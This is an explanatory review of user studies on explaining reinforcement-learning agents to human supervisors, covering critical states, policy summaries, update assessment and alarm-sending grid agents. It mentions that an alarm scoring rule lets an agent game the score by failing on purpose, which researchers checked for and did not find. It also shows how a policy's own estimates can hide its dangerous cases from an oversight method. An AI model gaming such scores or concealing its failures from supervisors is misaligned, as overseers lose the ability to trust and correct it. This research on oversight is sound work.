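Nobody can check what a policy would do in every state. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, argue that nobody needs to, because in most states the choice of action hardly matters. They propose showing people what the policy does in its critical states. A state $s$ is critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

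Here $Q(s,a)$ is the policy's own estimate of the return after action $a$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $t$ is a threshold that the designers choose. The left side is the expected loss from acting at random instead of taking the best action. The table gives invented values for a self-driving car.

| Situation | Brake | Keep going | Steer left | Steer right | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
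| Empty road | 9.6 | 10 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10 − 9.8 = 0.2 |
| Car in front brakes hard | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 9.5 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 10 − 9.7 = 0.3 |

With a threshold of 5, only the second situation is critical. The last row comes from a policy that has learned to stop for pedestrians only at crossings. Because the rule relies on the policy's own estimates, it leaves out the situation where this policy is most dangerous, and the passenger has to notice the omission.

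Huang and colleagues expected people to use critical states to decide whether to accept a policy and when to take over from it. A buyer might reject a policy that acted wrongly in a critical state, missed an important state or treated a harmless one as critical. A supervisor who accepted the policy would let it act in situations like those it had handled correctly, and take over in important situations that it hadn't recognised as critical.

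### Needless takeovers in Pong

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to errors in a set of critical states. They divided 72 people into six groups. One group learned only that a Pong policy won 95% of its games. The other groups saw hand-assembled sets of critical states, one correct and the others with a single flaw each. Participants then looked at six game situations, two of them critical, and said whether they would take control.

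When the policy made a wrong move, people rated it lower and were more inclined to take over. But leaving out an important state, or including a harmless one, had no significant effect on the ratings. People therefore seem worst at spotting the kind of omission that the pedestrian example depends on.

Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still chose to take control in the critical situations, although they had just watched the policy handle similar ones well. They tended to take control less often than the group that knew only the win rate, but with about a dozen people per group, the experiment could not measure such differences precisely.

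### Two drivers with similar crash rates

The main experiment used two neural-network policies that steered a simulated car past slower traffic. Policy A had trained for 10,000 iterations and policy B for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, once per 700 time steps for A and once per 640 for B, but B failed in a few simple situations that A could handle.

Sixty people judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another watched a one-minute video of each, and the third saw how each policy acted in random states. The researchers clustered the most critical states by similarity and picked one from each cluster to avoid showing ten versions of the same situation. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

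Participants who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from B than from A, while those who had seen videos or random states were not. Trust ratings alone would have mostly hidden this benefit, because the critical-states group tended to rate A higher, but not significantly.

This is encouraging, but participants were answering questions about pictures, not supervising a moving car. The analysis also combined all seven critical situations, so it doesn't show whether people chose to take over in the ones where B fails. Seeing critical states also made people less inclined to take over from either policy than seeing videos or random states did. This probably meant fewer needless takeovers from A, but it may also have meant leaving the car to B when it was about to crash.

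### Choosing a Pac-Man agent

Important moments can also serve as a summary of how an agent plays. In one experiment, 133 people watched short clips of three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards. For each pair, they chose which agent should play for them and earned a bonus if they chose the better one. This measures which agent people rely on, not when they would step in. People who saw clips of varied, important moments chose correctly in 2.1 of 3 comparisons on average, compared with 1.6 for people who saw random clips. Adding saliency maps to the important clips made no significant difference.

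Some of the same researchers then tried counterfactual images, which are screens altered slightly and meant to make the agent choose a different action. If an agent takes a detour but would go straight once a ghost is removed, the ghost probably explains the detour. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) analysed the answers of 81 people. Those who saw counterfactual images identified what mattered most to 1.65 of the three agents on average, compared with 0.8 for those who saw none. But they were no better at choosing an agent to play for them, whether the aim was to score more points or to survive longer.

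Huber and colleagues suggest that participants knew too little about the game to apply what they had learned. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score many points by eating ghosts. A supervisor can therefore know what an agent is trying to do without knowing whether it is the right thing to do. The images were also unreliable, as only 46% to 59% of them produced the intended action in separate tests on these agents.

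Another approach, reward decomposition, splits an agent's value estimates into a part for each source of reward. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adopted it because saliency maps had helped little. Huber and colleagues report that people scored 60% of the maximum for understanding with this method, 50% with counterfactual images and 37% with saliency maps. These figures come from separate experiments, so the ranking is tentative. Designers also have to build reward decomposition into the agent from the start.

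Pierson's master's thesis at Washington State University, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations*, found a similar gap between stated trust and understanding. The study gave 232 people video summaries of Ms. Pac-Man agents, explanations built from data about the agents' play, or both. Participants then predicted moves, identified risks and judged what the agents could do. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, but people's reported trust in an assessment did not track how well they did. The experiment tested what people understood about the agents, not whether they relied on them appropriately.

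### More trust in agents that failed

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) explained agents' failures by showing people what the agent had expected to see. Seventy people watched agents try to make coffee in a simulated kitchen after the researchers had moved, removed or blocked something. The agents had not encountered such changes in training and failed in all four scenarios. About half of the participants also saw generated pictures of the kitchen in which the agent would have taken the right action. This group identified the cause of the failure 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. Guessing would have succeeded about 6% of the time.

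The group that saw the pictures also reported significantly more trust, although every agent it had watched had failed. This could be reasonable, because someone who knows that an agent can't cope when the milk has moved can put the milk back. Participants may also have been rating the error report, because one item on the questionnaire asked whether they were wary of "the tool". Singh and colleagues did not measure reliance, which they could have done by showing participants several new kitchens and asking in which ones they would leave the agent to work alone.

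*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) reports a similar result with eight experienced strategy-game players. The players saw diagrams of how the numbers of different units affected one another, such as how more barracks lead to more soldiers. They correctly predicted what would happen next in eight of eight answers with the diagrams and four of eight without them. Even if all 16 answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Average ratings of confidence, predictability and reliability were all above 4 out of 5. The researchers call the study exploratory and did not measure reliance either.

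### Judging whether an update helped

Retraining gives people a new policy to assess, and they may assume it is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 people who made real decisions. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed replacing the agent with whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched the corrections. The researchers warned all participants that updates could make the agent worse.

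One group simply received each update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side on one board before accepting or rejecting the change. That board was either the one they had just corrected, a random one, or the one on which the two policies' scores differed most. When an update made the agent worse across all boards, 72.7% of people who saw the board with the largest score difference made the right choice, compared with 42.0% of those who saw the board they had corrected.

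The replay on the familiar board was accurate, but it misled people because an update can improve play on one board while making it worse on most others. Participants still rated this replay better for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent, and overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between replay types.

After five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play another game, with a bonus that depended on the score. In the contrasting-board group, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. No other group showed this difference. This suggests that people in the contrasting-board group were better at judging when to rely on the agent, although the comparison doesn't account for how well each person would have played.

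To find the most revealing board, the method has to score both policies on many boards using the true reward. Designers who can do that could simply tell the user which policy has the higher average score.

### How an explanation can raise trust in a bad policy

As the example of the familiar board shows, a true explanation can cause over-trust if it covers only the cases where a policy does well. An explanation may also make people feel they understand an agent, and they may take this feeling as a sign that the agent is competent. An inaccurate explanation can make a policy look more sensible than it is.

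An explanation method that works for one policy may also fail for another. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people, in nine groups of 30, which of two agents was safer when an attacker interfered with both. Only one agent had added protection. Some groups saw estimates of reward and risk at a few dangerous moments, some saw a diagram of the agent's overall behaviour, and some saw a combination. With one type of protection, only 40% of people who saw the estimates picked the safer agent, compared with 83% of those who saw the diagram. With another type, 93% of those who saw the estimates did.

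Twelve out of 30 is close enough to half that the first group may have been guessing. That would be a poor result, because participants had also watched videos in which the agent failed without protection and succeeded with it. One possible reason is that the researchers chose to explain the riskiest moments, when even a safe agent can look dangerous. The combined diagrams were not very accurate either, predicting the protected agents' actions correctly only about a third of the time.

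### A study that would detect over-trust

Suppose researchers test two explanations, X and Y, on a good policy that succeeds in 80 of 100 situations and a poor one that succeeds in 40. In each situation, a supervisor either leaves the policy alone or takes over. The right decision is to leave it alone when it would succeed and to take over when it would fail.

| Explanation | Left alone when it would succeed | Left alone when it would fail | Right decisions, good policy | Right decisions, poor policy |
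|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 70 | 60 |
| X | 95% | 90% | 78 | 44 |
| Y | 85% | 20% | 84 | 82 |

X makes people rely on the policy almost regardless of whether it will work. It would probably do well on a trust questionnaire and, compared with no explanation, on a count of right decisions with the good policy. The harm is obvious only with the poor policy or in a count of the failures that people allowed, which rises from 10 to 18 with the good policy.

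To detect over-trust, a study needs a good policy and a poor one, a group that sees no explanation, and enough situations in which each policy fails. Participants should make decisions that affect their pay. In a simulator, researchers can also let the policy continue from the moment of each takeover to see whether the person needed to step in. Another group could see explanations taken from a different policy. If its trust rises as much as that of the group shown the correct explanations, people aren't responding to the explanations' content.

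*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses part of this design to study a non-RL system that detects attacks on drones. The study records operators' decisions before and after they see the system's output. This distinguishes operators who switched from a wrong answer to correct advice from those who switched from a right answer to incorrect advice.

Even in a well-designed study, researchers have to include far more failures than a deployed system would produce, or they would wait too long to see any. This is a problem because participants who see a failure every few minutes will probably stay more alert than a supervisor who sees one a year.

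### Agents that call for help

An agent can warn people when it is likely to fail, instead of explaining itself in advance. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) built a competition around this idea, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. Each agent ran a simulated power grid for up to a week while an opponent disconnected lines. The agent could send a human operator an alarm naming which of three areas was in danger.

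An agent that sends alarms constantly is no help, so the researchers gave each one a limited budget $\alpha$ for the operator's attention. It changes every five minutes:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent sends an alarm} \\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A day has 288 five-minute steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. An alarm requires a budget of at least 1. An agent that uses the full 3 at once has to wait 16 hours to send another alarm.

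When a blackout occurred, an alarm counted only if the agent had sent it 10 to 60 minutes earlier, and 35 minutes was ideal. An alarm that named the wrong area lost a third of the points. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, while a week without a blackout scored 100. Alarms made up 30% of the final score and the cost of running the grid the other 70%.

The winning agent kept the grid running in 16 of 24 scenarios and gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts. The runner-up warned before four of eight. Both were poor at naming the right area. The winner sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the test. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then resolved, but an operator would have answered many alarms for each blackout that followed.

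The researchers also found that it was harder to produce valid warnings for a more capable agent. They attached a simple alarm rule to an agent that did nothing and to one that took corrective action, and ran both until they failed. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the active one. An improved rule raised these figures to 21 and 13. The passive agent failed for obvious reasons, such as an overload after a line went down. The active agent could fix many of those problems, so its remaining failures were harder to predict. Better agents may therefore need help less often but be worse at signalling when they need it.

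This scoring also gives an agent a reason to game it, because a blackout at the right time after an alarm earns as many alarm points as no blackout. Marot and colleagues looked for agents that failed on purpose and found none.

### Tests with grid operators

The competition used an attention budget in place of human operators, so the results don't show whether a person would have prevented the blackouts or begun to ignore the alarms. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that people might judge an agent better from its measured reliability than from the confidence it reports, and they call for user studies to test this. For instance, a grid operator could see how many of an agent's past alarms came before a real emergency.

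AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project, lists an alarm function alongside the RL agents in its assistant for grid operators. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes the project's protocols for assessing operators' trust and workload. These are preparations for testing the alarms with people, not test results.

Operators have tested other kinds of decision aid. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) had operators solve grid problems with and without a machine-learning recommender, and examined their performance and trust. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied a tool in the control room of the Dutch grid operator TenneT. The tool offers several ways to prevent overloads, which it finds by optimisation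 rather than RL.

All eight senior operators who used the TenneT tool took part in the test. Their average trust score was 69 out of 100, and they completed most of the set tasks without help. But the researchers acknowledge that the tool never gave poor advice during the test. An operator who accepted every suggestion could therefore have completed every task.
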